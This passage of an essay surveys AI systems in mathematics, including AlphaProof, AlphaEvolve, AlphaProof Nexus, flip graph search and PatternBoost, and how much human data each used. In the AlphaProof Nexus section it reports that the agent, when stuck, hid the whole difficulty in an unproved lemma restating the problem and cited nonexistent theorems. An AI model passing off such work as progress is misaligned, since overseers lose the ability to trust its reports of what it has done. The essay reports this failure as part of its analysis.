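
AlphaFold has no such protection, because an error in a measured structure becomes part of its training target. AlphaProof is protected only during training. In a test, a wrong translation would mean solving the wrong problem, so experts translated all the benchmark problems by hand.

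Mistakes use up computation and affect which kinds of mathematics the agent practises. This may partly explain why AlphaProof was weak at combinatorics.

### The main training loop

A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements the agent attempts. It keeps the difficulty suitable, as an opponent of equal strength does in Go. New problems and those the agent solves only some of the time get top priority. A problem still unsolved after eight or more attempts gets a tenth of that priority, and one the agent has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth. Once the agent disproves a statement, the matchmaker never assigns it again. The budget for each attempt starts at 250 simulations and grows after recent failures to as many as 16,000.

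The agent then searches for a proof, and a learner updates the network from the results. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and learns only from the states and tactics in proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, whereas AlphaZero learns from every game, including the ones it loses.

Human proofs remained part of the training data throughout. In each batch of 4,096 state–tactic pairs, 10% came from Mathlib and 90% from the agent's own proofs. The main run lasted about 1 million steps, which works out to about 410 million examples from Mathlib, or about 1,400 repetitions of each of the 300,000 human pairs. The matchmaker's pool also contained about 3,500 problems that people had translated by hand.

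The solve rate on test problems rose throughout the run. Hubert and colleagues plot this rise starting from the fine-tuned network, before any RL, but give no figure for that starting point. They report that the final agent solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

### Practising on variants of a single problem

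For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test, which the team calls test-time RL. The agent can't learn from a problem it never solves, so it trains on easier or related versions until it can solve the original.

Gemini writes the variants. Its prompt includes examples from a collection of 791 pairs, each a Lean problem and a variant of it. The examples illustrate strategies mathematicians use, such as simplifying a problem, generalizing it, or guessing an intermediate result. For the 2020 inequality above, a variant might use three numbers instead of four. Another program makes systematic small changes to the assumptions and goals. Gemini then writes variants of the most promising variants, for up to 15 rounds, and the result is hundreds of thousands of valid statements for one problem.

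A copy of the trained agent then goes through the RL loop again with these statements and the original problem. In this phase, 25% of each batch comes from a fixed dataset that combines the Mathlib pairs with samples from the main agent. The process stops when the agent solves the original problem.

Like self-play, test-time RL generates problems near the agent's level. But the problems come from a language model trained on a very large amount of human text, and Hubert and colleagues found that the quality and number of these variants affected how well the method worked.

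### The 2024 Olympiad

The team stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges had agreed to this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formally stated problems. The experts were unable to translate one combinatorics problem throughout the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

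Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each, using Python and some hand-written examples, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then searched for ten minutes for a refutation of each wrong candidate. It refuted 99% of them for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

The finished proofs don't show the guessing stage. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, co-author Wieser (2025) took questions about the work. A participant noticed that the published proof of Problem 2 just verifies that (1, 1) is the only solution, and asked whether Lean could also express the guessing that came before it. A general language model had made the guess.

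AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time RL on each, whereas contestants had nine hours in total. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution full marks. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

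Mathlib lacked good support for geometric ideas such as inscribed circles, so many olympiad geometry questions could not be stated in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore took the geometry problem. Mathlib's contents limited AlphaProof in much the same way that the designers' choice of instructions limited which programs AlphaDev could find.

### Benchmark results and computing cost

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They tested it on 189 Putnam problems that they had kept out of training.

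| System and computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), largest budget | 88.9% | no result | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, had the best earlier results on miniF2F and PutnamBench, the two sets where a comparison exists. The miniF2F comparison is approximate because the AlphaProof team corrected some faulty problems in that set. On PutnamBench, the gap is too large for such details to matter.

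The scores differ a great deal by subject, and they follow the translator's accuracy quite closely:

| Subject | IMO problems translated correctly | IMO problems solved at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

Experts translated the test problems, so bad translations of those can't explain AlphaProof's weaker results in combinatorics. It may have practised on fewer sensible combinatorics problems. But combinatorics is also awkward to express in Lean, as the experts found at the 2024 contest, and that could make both translating and proving harder. The published experiments don't separate these two explanations.

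DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days over the project to translate the human problems into Lean, and about 80,000 for the main RL run, in which AlphaProof learned to prove them. Test-time RL took about 500 TPU-days per problem, so running it on all 258 past IMO problems would take 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main RL run.

### How much of AlphaProof came from people

AlphaProof received five of the six kinds of human input. Only measurements are missing, as one would expect in mathematics.

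| Kind of human input | What AlphaProof received |
|---|---|
| Measurements | None |
| Examples of people doing the task | 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, about 2,500 expert translations, 791 pairs of problems and variants |
| Problems set by people | About 1 million in ordinary language and about 3,500 in Lean |
| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens for the prover, as well as the text that Gemini learned from |
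| Rules and libraries | Lean, Mathlib and about 100 extra elementary theorems |
| Design choices | The reward, the rule for subgoals, the matchmaker's priorities and others |

Some people nevertheless describe AlphaProof as mainly self-taught. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that it learned by trial and error "without human intervention", then explained that the team had fed it a million translated problems. Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more careful case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and co-authored the AlphaProof paper, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that AI will come to learn mostly from its own experience and offer AlphaProof as an early example. By their count, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. *The Era of Experience*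 (Silver, 2025), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, lists AlphaProof alongside AlphaZero.

Those counts differ from the AlphaProof paper's 300,000 state–tactic pairs and 80 million statements. A single proof contains several pairs, so the two starting figures may be compatible. More seriously, Silver and Sutton don't mention the 300 billion tokens of pretraining or that the agent's practice problems came from people.

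Silver and Sutton do have a good point about the proofs themselves. Nobody showed AlphaProof how to solve Problem 6, and the network generated nine-tenths of its own training data in the main RL run. They also say that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and the printed proofs support this. The proofs pack long chains of reasoning into single lines, and several name a variable `and`. A person would avoid both, because other people have to read the result. AlphaProof's reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof and how many tactics it used.

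Others emphasise the human contribution. In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible". In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), a collection of reactions from outside experts, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras pointed to the "considerable human expertise" needed to formalise the problems. The computer scientist Teodoro Calonge described the work as pretrained models with an adaptation layer on top. His description understates the role of RL, which took 80,000 TPU-days and made the agent far stronger than the network that had only imitated Mathlib.

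Retraining AlphaProof without the pretraining or the Mathlib stage could settle part of the disagreement. Hubert and colleagues report no such ablation, so nobody outside DeepMind can say how much of AlphaProof's final strength depended on those stages. For Go, DeepMind removed the human games and trained again, and the resulting system, AlphaGo Zero, was stronger than the version trained on them. AlphaGeometry 2's developers also ran such a test and found that pretraining on mathematical text gave no lasting advantage, but they had an unlimited supply of synthetic theorems, which AlphaProof did not.

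I suspect the human proofs matter least in the long run, as the human games did in Go. They gave the agent a way to start, and with enough computation something else might have done the same. The million problems are much harder to replace. Without them, the agent would have had Lean and a search algorithm but almost nothing to prove. Mathlib would also be hard to replace, even if the network never trained on its proofs, because the agent uses its definitions and theorems in nearly everything it does. AlphaProof found its own proofs, but it did not learn without human data, and no published version has come close to doing so.

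General language models soon caught up with AlphaProof. The Decoder reported that in 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language, without formal tools. Google DeepMind also entered Gemini that year without Lean, and a participant in Wieser's thread asked whether this meant AlphaProof's approach was lacking.

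## AlphaEvolve and the move to general language models

Google DeepMind was already moving away from specialised systems when it entered Gemini at the 2025 Olympiad without Lean. Researchers who had built AlphaTensor and AlphaProof were now working on systems in which Gemini, a general language model trained on human text, does most of the search by proposing ideas, and a program still checks them. Matej Balog worked on AlphaTensor and then on AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improves computer programs. Thomas Hubert, first author of the AlphaProof paper, also co-authored the paper on AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that writes Lean proofs for open problems.

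### FunSearch and the cap set problem

The change began with FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. In the card game Set, where each card has four features with three possible values, a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set. For $n = 8$ the largest known cap set had 496 members, and FunSearch found one with 512, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts.

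FunSearch found the 512 lists by searching for a program that could generate them. People wrote a short program that starts with an empty collection, goes through the lists in order of priority, and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Another program ran each version and measured the resulting cap set, and the best versions went into the prompt for the next attempts. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the system, describe this method in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*.

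FunSearch used Codey, a Google language model for computer code. Its training data apparently had nothing specific to do with cap sets or even with mathematics, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). Codey probably learned little from human code beyond which programs are plausible, but that still helped. On a related problem, FunSearch found sets that its developers could not find with a SAT solver, a genetic algorithm that made random changes, or a different language model.

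### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch's successor can edit entire programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a first program, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number, and marks the parts that may change.
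2. The system picks a program from its database, adds a few other good ones as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The person can add equations, instructions or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of the old code and its replacement.
4. The evaluation function scores the edited program. Candidates face easy tests first, so weak ones drop out before the expensive tests.
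5. The program and its scores go into the database. The database favours high scores but also keeps a variety of programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. The next round draws on it.

Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro write the edits. Flash, which is faster, covers a wide range of ideas, while the stronger Pro occasionally contributes deeper ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Gemini's parameters stay fixed throughout the loop, and all the progress accumulates in the database, whereas AlphaZero stores its progress in its network. The evaluation function scores Gemini's suggestions, much as the rules of Go determine who wins AlphaZero's games. This protects the system from Gemini's mistakes, because bad suggestions get low scores.

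AlphaEvolve asks much more of its language model than FunSearch did:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Attempts needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one attempt | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| What the model sees | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, scores, background material |
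| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal, non-overlapping spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592.

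People contributed to AlphaEvolve's results in several ways besides writing the text Gemini was pretrained on. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to phrase them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that the user typically provides the evaluator. Writing a good one can take a long time. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months refining their goals because they discovered some of the constraints only by looking at results.

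### What happens with a weaker model

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the search for matrix multiplication methods. They tested five reduced versions:

- The language model always started from the same first program, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- Gemini no longer wrote extra instructions for its own prompts.
- Gemini could edit only the loss function, not the whole program.
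- A single small language model replaced the mixture of Flash and Pro.

All five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve did worse than the complete system. On the problem of touching spheres, the team removed only two parts, evolution and background information, and the results worsened each time. The paper plots a combined score averaged over three runs, so it is hard to tell how many multiplications each part saved, whereas AlphaTensor's ablations were measured directly in multiplications.

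The small-model result matters most here because FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. By 2025, the answers evidently drew more on what the language model had learned. But the small model was also a general language model, so the experiment compares a weaker model with stronger ones and does not measure the value of human text itself.

Classical genetic programming, which alters programs using mutation rules that people write by hand, is the nearest thing to an AlphaEvolve without human data. Novikov and colleagues argue that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the field, but they did not run a genetic programming system for comparison.

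### Matrix multiplication by three methods

Matrix multiplication allows a fairly direct comparison of methods, because researchers have applied an RL agent, a language model, and a search without learning to the same small matrix sizes.

AlphaTensor learned to play a game in which each move subtracts a rank-one tensor, corresponding to one multiplication, from a target tensor. AlphaEvolve instead improved a program that searches for methods of multiplying matrices. It started with a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts random vectors until their rank-one tensors add up to the target. AlphaEvolve scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it did so from different random starts. The evaluator rounded every entry in the vectors to a whole or half number, so the methods it accepted are exact.

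Gemini needed 15 successive edits to reach the version shown in the paper. The edits added random noise to the optimiser's steps, a penalty for entries far from whole or half numbers, and a limit on large values that tightens and relaxes in cycles. Machine-learning engineers commonly use techniques like these. The finished search program contains no human data, but its techniques came from a model trained on a great deal of human code. The team also helped by asking in plain English for near-integer solutions, and for some sizes it got better results by putting its own ideas into the first program.

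AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 sizes. These are some of its results, where 3 × 4 × 7 means multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix:

| Size | School method | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 × 7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 × 5 | 80 | 62 | 61 |
| 4 × 5 × 6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 | 93 | 93 |

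The method with 48 multiplications attracted the most attention. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only modulo 2, and for 56 years nobody had found a method for real or complex numbers that used fewer than 49 and also worked on blocks of larger matrices. Using 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to $\log_4 48 \approx 2.792$, which gives about 10% fewer multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. However, the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and a complex multiplication takes several real ones. This extra work is a constant factor, so it doesn't change the exponent, but it outweighs the reduction at practical sizes.

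**Flip graph search** uses neither a neural network nor human text. Kauers and Moosbauer introduced it in 2023. A scheme is any list of rank-one tensors that adds up to the matrix multiplication tensor, so the school method and Strassen's method are both schemes. When two terms share a factor, a flip rewrites them:

$$A\otimes B\otimes C + A\otimes B'\otimes C' \;=\; A\otimes B\otimes (C+C') + A\otimes (B'-B)\otimes C'$$

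*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) gives this form. The two sides are equal, so the new scheme is also correct, and it has the same number of multiplications. Occasionally, though, two terms can merge. For instance, if $B' = B$, the last term vanishes and the scheme has one fewer multiplication. The program makes random flips and applies such reductions when it finds them.

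*Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) describes two later improvements by Arai and colleagues. One is a move that adds a multiplication so the search can escape a dead end. The other is to start from a good scheme for a smaller size instead of the school method. Most searches work modulo 2 for speed and then try to convert the result to whole numbers, but this misses schemes containing the fraction ½, which cannot exist modulo 2. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) reports a search modulo 3 that found such schemes, some of which beat the modulo 2 results.

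Since AlphaEvolve's paper, flip graph searches have produced far more records than any language model in the sources here. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reduced the number of multiplications needed for about thirty matrix sizes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) did so for 79 sizes, up to 16 × 16 × 16, using a laptop and workstations. One of the new schemes, for 4 × 4 × 10, has a lower exponent than Strassen's algorithm. The exponent of an $n \times m \times p$ scheme with $R$ multiplications is $3\log R / \log(nmp)$, so this scheme must use at most 115 multiplications, compared with 160 for the school method.

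The methods also build on each other. AlphaEvolve's 61 multiplications for the 4 × 4 × 5 case beat the 62 from Kauers and Moosbauer's first flip graph paper. The 2026 search starts from schemes that it assembles out of smaller ones, so its records can depend on small schemes that other methods found.

A general language model has therefore been useful but not necessary for matrix multiplication. The flip rule is human mathematics closely suited to that problem, much as Ullrich and Hack's hand-built search was suited to sorting. The rule does not help with touching spheres, whereas AlphaEvolve needed only a new evaluator to work on them.

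### AlphaProof Nexus

The same change reached formal proof a year later. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) present AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. A person gives the system a Lean file that states a theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem in ordinary language, edits the file, and gets Lean's error messages after every edit. When a session ends without a complete proof, Gemini writes what it learned into the file as a comment, and a new session continues from there. The basic agent runs several of these loops in parallel without sharing information between them.

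The team added a way for Gemini to send a gap in the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. It also added a shared pool of unfinished proofs, modelled on AlphaEvolve's database. Lean can only check whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper Gemini model compares the unfinished ones and ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. A version of AlphaZero's search rule then uses the rankings to decide which attempt to continue, so its estimates now come from a language model's judgement instead of the results of games.

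Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent, which has both additions, on 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators and translated into Lean by volunteers. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of them had been open for 56 years. Two others were variants of the listed problems, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős himself. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini had translated.

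One of the nine problems shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. Let $A$ be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and $B$ the same in base 4. The question is whether sums of a number from $A$ and a number from $B$ make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in the sense of lower density. In one run, Gemini guessed that the answer was no and broke the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but the central one. Gemini then split that lemma into three, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved the rest.

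When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the problem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it relied on "known" theorems that don't exist. Neither failure could pass as a finished proof, because Lean detects the gaps.

To find out which parts mattered, the team reran the nine solved problems with simpler agents. The basic agent solved all nine with 100 attempts at each. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on the others they plotted. The team had picked the nine problems because the full agent solved them, so the test favoured the full agent, which makes the basic agent's success more impressive.

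The choice of language model mattered much more. With either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine, and giving one of them AlphaProof as a tool didn't change that. AlphaProof alone also solved none, but it was limited to about 64 TPU-hours per problem and ran without test-time RL, the method behind its Olympiad results.

Tsoukalas and colleagues interpret these results as a "shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". They attribute the basic agent's success to improvements in language models during the project. When they planned the project, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems.

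Other provers have since tried the same problems. *h1* (2026) reports a comparison on six of them. The prover h1 solved five, and every attempt at the sixth, which is about bases 3 and 4, ran into Lean's time limits.

The basic agent's prompt includes the story of how George Dantzig solved two famous open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework, along with a request that Gemini believe in its ability. This kind of prompt makes sense only for a network trained on human text.

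### General models in mathematics, 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points, which is gold-medal level. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the organisers certified Gemini's, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes its entry as a general-purpose reasoning model.

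Research problems followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, most of them easy by research standards. One was a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least ten years, and said each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

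In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kakaes notes in *Transformation*, *Quanta Magazine*'s mathematics newsletter, that a long research programme made the result possible and that there is a dispute over who deserves the credit.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, written by a model it has not released. Chen reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) that OpenAI estimates each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of those without it because of a sign error.

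Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main claim is correct. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. For example, OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the paper's Lean code covers only a corollary. The proof may still be right, but Lean hasn't checked it. In December OpenAI posted six papers arguing that a space can match the four-dimensional sphere in its topology but differ in its smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean did accept the central theorem in that case.

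AI has also begun to write the definitions that Lean proofs depend on, whereas human experts check the definitions in Mathlib. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them, and thought the best evidence that they are right was that the proof exists.

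In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcome AI's new strength at proving theorems but warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Rules and libraries were the only human input that every earlier system used, and models trained on human text are now starting to supply them.

### A disputed discovery in biology

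Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and the role of human data in a biological discovery is harder to trace. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its biology lab had found an unusual DNA pattern in viral genomes. The lab had used about 950 agents running Anthropic's language model Claude to search DNA databases for 21 hours. The pattern belongs to an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

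Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

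If Anthropic is right on both points, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through Claude. Two groups that study the same kind of data can find the same thing independently. But the company's answer doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion, which is about how much Anthropic's staff steered the agents.

Similar doubts arise whenever a general model makes a discovery. Ellenberg and colleagues warn that any model trained after the FunSearch paper may have seen the record-breaking cap set program, so finding it again is weak evidence of discovery. The Erdős problem from the Chinese test raises the same doubt. AlphaGo Zero could not have copied its corner sequences from human games, because it was trained on none.

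### Why developers switched

The same general model can be used in many fields. AlphaTensor needed its own game, network and synthetic demonstrations, and its training was useful only for multiplying matrices. AlphaProof's costly training produced a system that only proves theorems. With general models, AlphaEvolve has worked on matrices, sphere arrangements and chip circuits, using a new evaluator for each, and AlphaProof Nexus has worked on problems in graph theory, algebraic geometry and quantum optics. Companies also train general models for other customers, so a research team gets a stronger system whenever a new model comes out.

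General models also work on problems as people state them. The models that won gold in 2025 read the English text, whereas AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof needed each problem translated into a formal language, which was hard or impossible for some problems.

Human text also contains mathematical techniques. One of the Erdős proofs by AlphaProof Nexus combines the Chinese remainder theorem with sets that avoid evenly spaced triples, both well known to number theorists. A system that learned without human data would have to rediscover these ideas. Human text did not always help this much. In 2024, GPT-4's suggestions to AlphaGeometry's engine were weak.

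For practical work, the form of the answer can decide the matter. Google wanted a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres, and its engineers chose AlphaEvolve over deep RL. AlphaEvolve's answer was a short formula. If a job would use a share $r_c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $r_m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

$$-\left(r_c + r_m + \frac{r_m}{r_c} + \frac{r_c}{r_m}\right)$$

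The first two terms favour machines with plenty of spare capacity, and the last two favour machines where the job uses processor and memory in equal proportion, so that neither runs out while the other is still free. The formula recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it performed better than the RL approach, and that engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do, which is difficult with a trained network.

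The strongest current systems for research mathematics, both formal and informal, are typically built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, according to Aarhus University, where a co-author of the AlphaProof Nexus paper works. The move to general models has gone furthest where a program or a reader can check the answer. AlphaEvolve's developers say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, and they exclude tasks that require experiments by hand, which include much of natural science.

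## Small networks trained afresh for a single scientific problem

A researcher with one narrow problem and a program that scores answers quickly can still make discoveries without a general model. They may need only a network small enough to train on a single graphics processor (GPU). The network starts from random parameters, learns from candidate answers that a program generates or directly from an equation, and cannot be used for any other problem. Researchers have used such networks, without training them on human text, to refute a 30-year-old conjecture, find new solutions of fluid equations and control the plasma in fusion experiments.

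### PatternBoost

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building mathematical objects that are as large as possible under some rule. The method alternates between a local search, which improves an object through small changes, and a transformer that learns from the best objects so far.

Their introductory example concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. How many edges can a graph with 20 vertices have if no three edges form a triangle? The answer, 100, is well known. It comes from splitting the vertices into two groups of ten and joining every vertex in one group to every vertex in the other. PatternBoost got there as follows:

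1. **Search.** Starting with no edges, a program added random edges that made no triangle until it could add no more. It did this 40,000 times. Most graphs had around 66 edges, and the best two had 99.
2. **Train.** The program kept the best quarter and wrote each graph as a string of symbols. A tiny transformer learned to predict the next symbol, as GPT-3 predicts the next token of a text.
3. **Generate.** The transformer produced 100,000 new strings, of which 37,000 described a valid graph.
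4. **Repair.** The local search deleted edges until no triangles remained, then added random ones again. This time it reached 100 edges 46 times.

The best graphs then became the next training set. After five more rounds, almost all the graphs the transformer produced had the two-group structure, which nobody had programmed in. The local search was essential, because without it the best graph after fifty rounds had only 48 edges.

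PatternBoost's main result concerns the six-dimensional cube, which has 64 corners and 192 edges. Any corner is at most six steps from any other, and the problem is to find the fewest edges that keep this true. The conjectured minimum was 82, from a construction that picks two opposite corners and gives every other corner one edge leading towards each of them. PatternBoost found a graph with 81 edges, the first progress on the problem in 30 years. Charton and colleagues noticed that some corners in the new graph have edges leading in only one of the two directions. For the five-dimensional cube, PatternBoost found nothing better than the conjectured minimum.

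### Where it worked well and where it struggled

PatternBoost did less well on other problems. One is to find a grid of 0s and 1s that avoids a certain pattern and has the largest possible permanent, a number computed from its entries. For a 25 × 25 grid, the plain local search reached 641,000 and PatternBoost reached 5,101,230. The team also spent two weeks writing a specialised search by hand, which did slightly better, reaching 5,200,384.

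The hardest test was to find the graph with the most edges and no cycle of four vertices. For 33 vertices, the team trained over 100 models for more than three weeks, and one succeeded. *Axplorer* (Alfarano and Charton, 2026) presents a faster version of PatternBoost from the company Axiom. Its transformer reads a list of the graph's edges, whereas PatternBoost's read an entry for every possible edge, nearly all of them zeros.

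| Vertices | Best known | PatternBoost | Axplorer | Candidates Axplorer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 2.1 million |
| 33 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 2.6 million |
| 34 | 102 | 95 | 102 | 3.6 million |
| 40 | 127 | 117 | 127 | 13.1 million |

For 33 vertices, PatternBoost needed 116.5 million candidates. Axplorer took 2.5 hours and about $3 of rented computing. Mathematicians already knew these optimal values from other methods, so the table measures efficiency and contains no discoveries.

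Other teams have used PatternBoost for new results. Several looked for graphs whose counts break log-concavity, an expected pattern in which the square of each number in a list is at least the product of its two neighbours. In *Axplorer*, the slides for a June 2026 talk, Charton (2026) credits Sun and Ramos with new counterexamples to an Erdős conjecture of this type. *Trees and Graphs with Non Log-concave Dominating Set Sequence via AI Tools* (2026) reuses their code for a related count.

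### What people supply to PatternBoost

The same paper on dominating sets lists the inputs: a reward function, a local search and a way of representing the object. The mathematician also picks the problem and interprets any surprising answer. PatternBoost uses no human data, because its transformer learns only from objects that a program built.

These choices can matter more than the network. *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) applies Axplorer to three geometry problems. One is about crossing every square in a set of unit squares with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. A common shortcut allows fractions of a line, which makes the problem easy to solve but can give too low an answer. The team looked for sets of squares that make the ratio of the true answer to the shortcut's answer as large as possible.

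The best known ratio was 3/2, from four squares that need three lines where the shortcut gives two. With generic settings, the system found only trivial examples. After the team redesigned the representation, the local search and the formula for ranking candidates, it reached 20/13 ≈ 1.54. Only one of the 27 combinations they tried reached that ratio, and longer runs didn't help. An expert then restated the problem in terms of a staircase arrangement, and the search reached 14/9 ≈ 1.56. The system set no records on the other two problems.

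### Comparisons with language-model agents

AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini rewrites programs, has worked on two of PatternBoost's problems. One is to place as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The other is to place as many points as possible in a cubic grid with no five on a sphere or a plane.

| Problem | PatternBoost, 2024 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
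| No isosceles triangle, 64 × 64 | 110 | 112 |
| No isosceles triangle, 100 × 100 | 160 | 164 |
| No five on a sphere, side 7 | 20 | 21 |
| No five on a sphere, side 10 | 27 | 28 |

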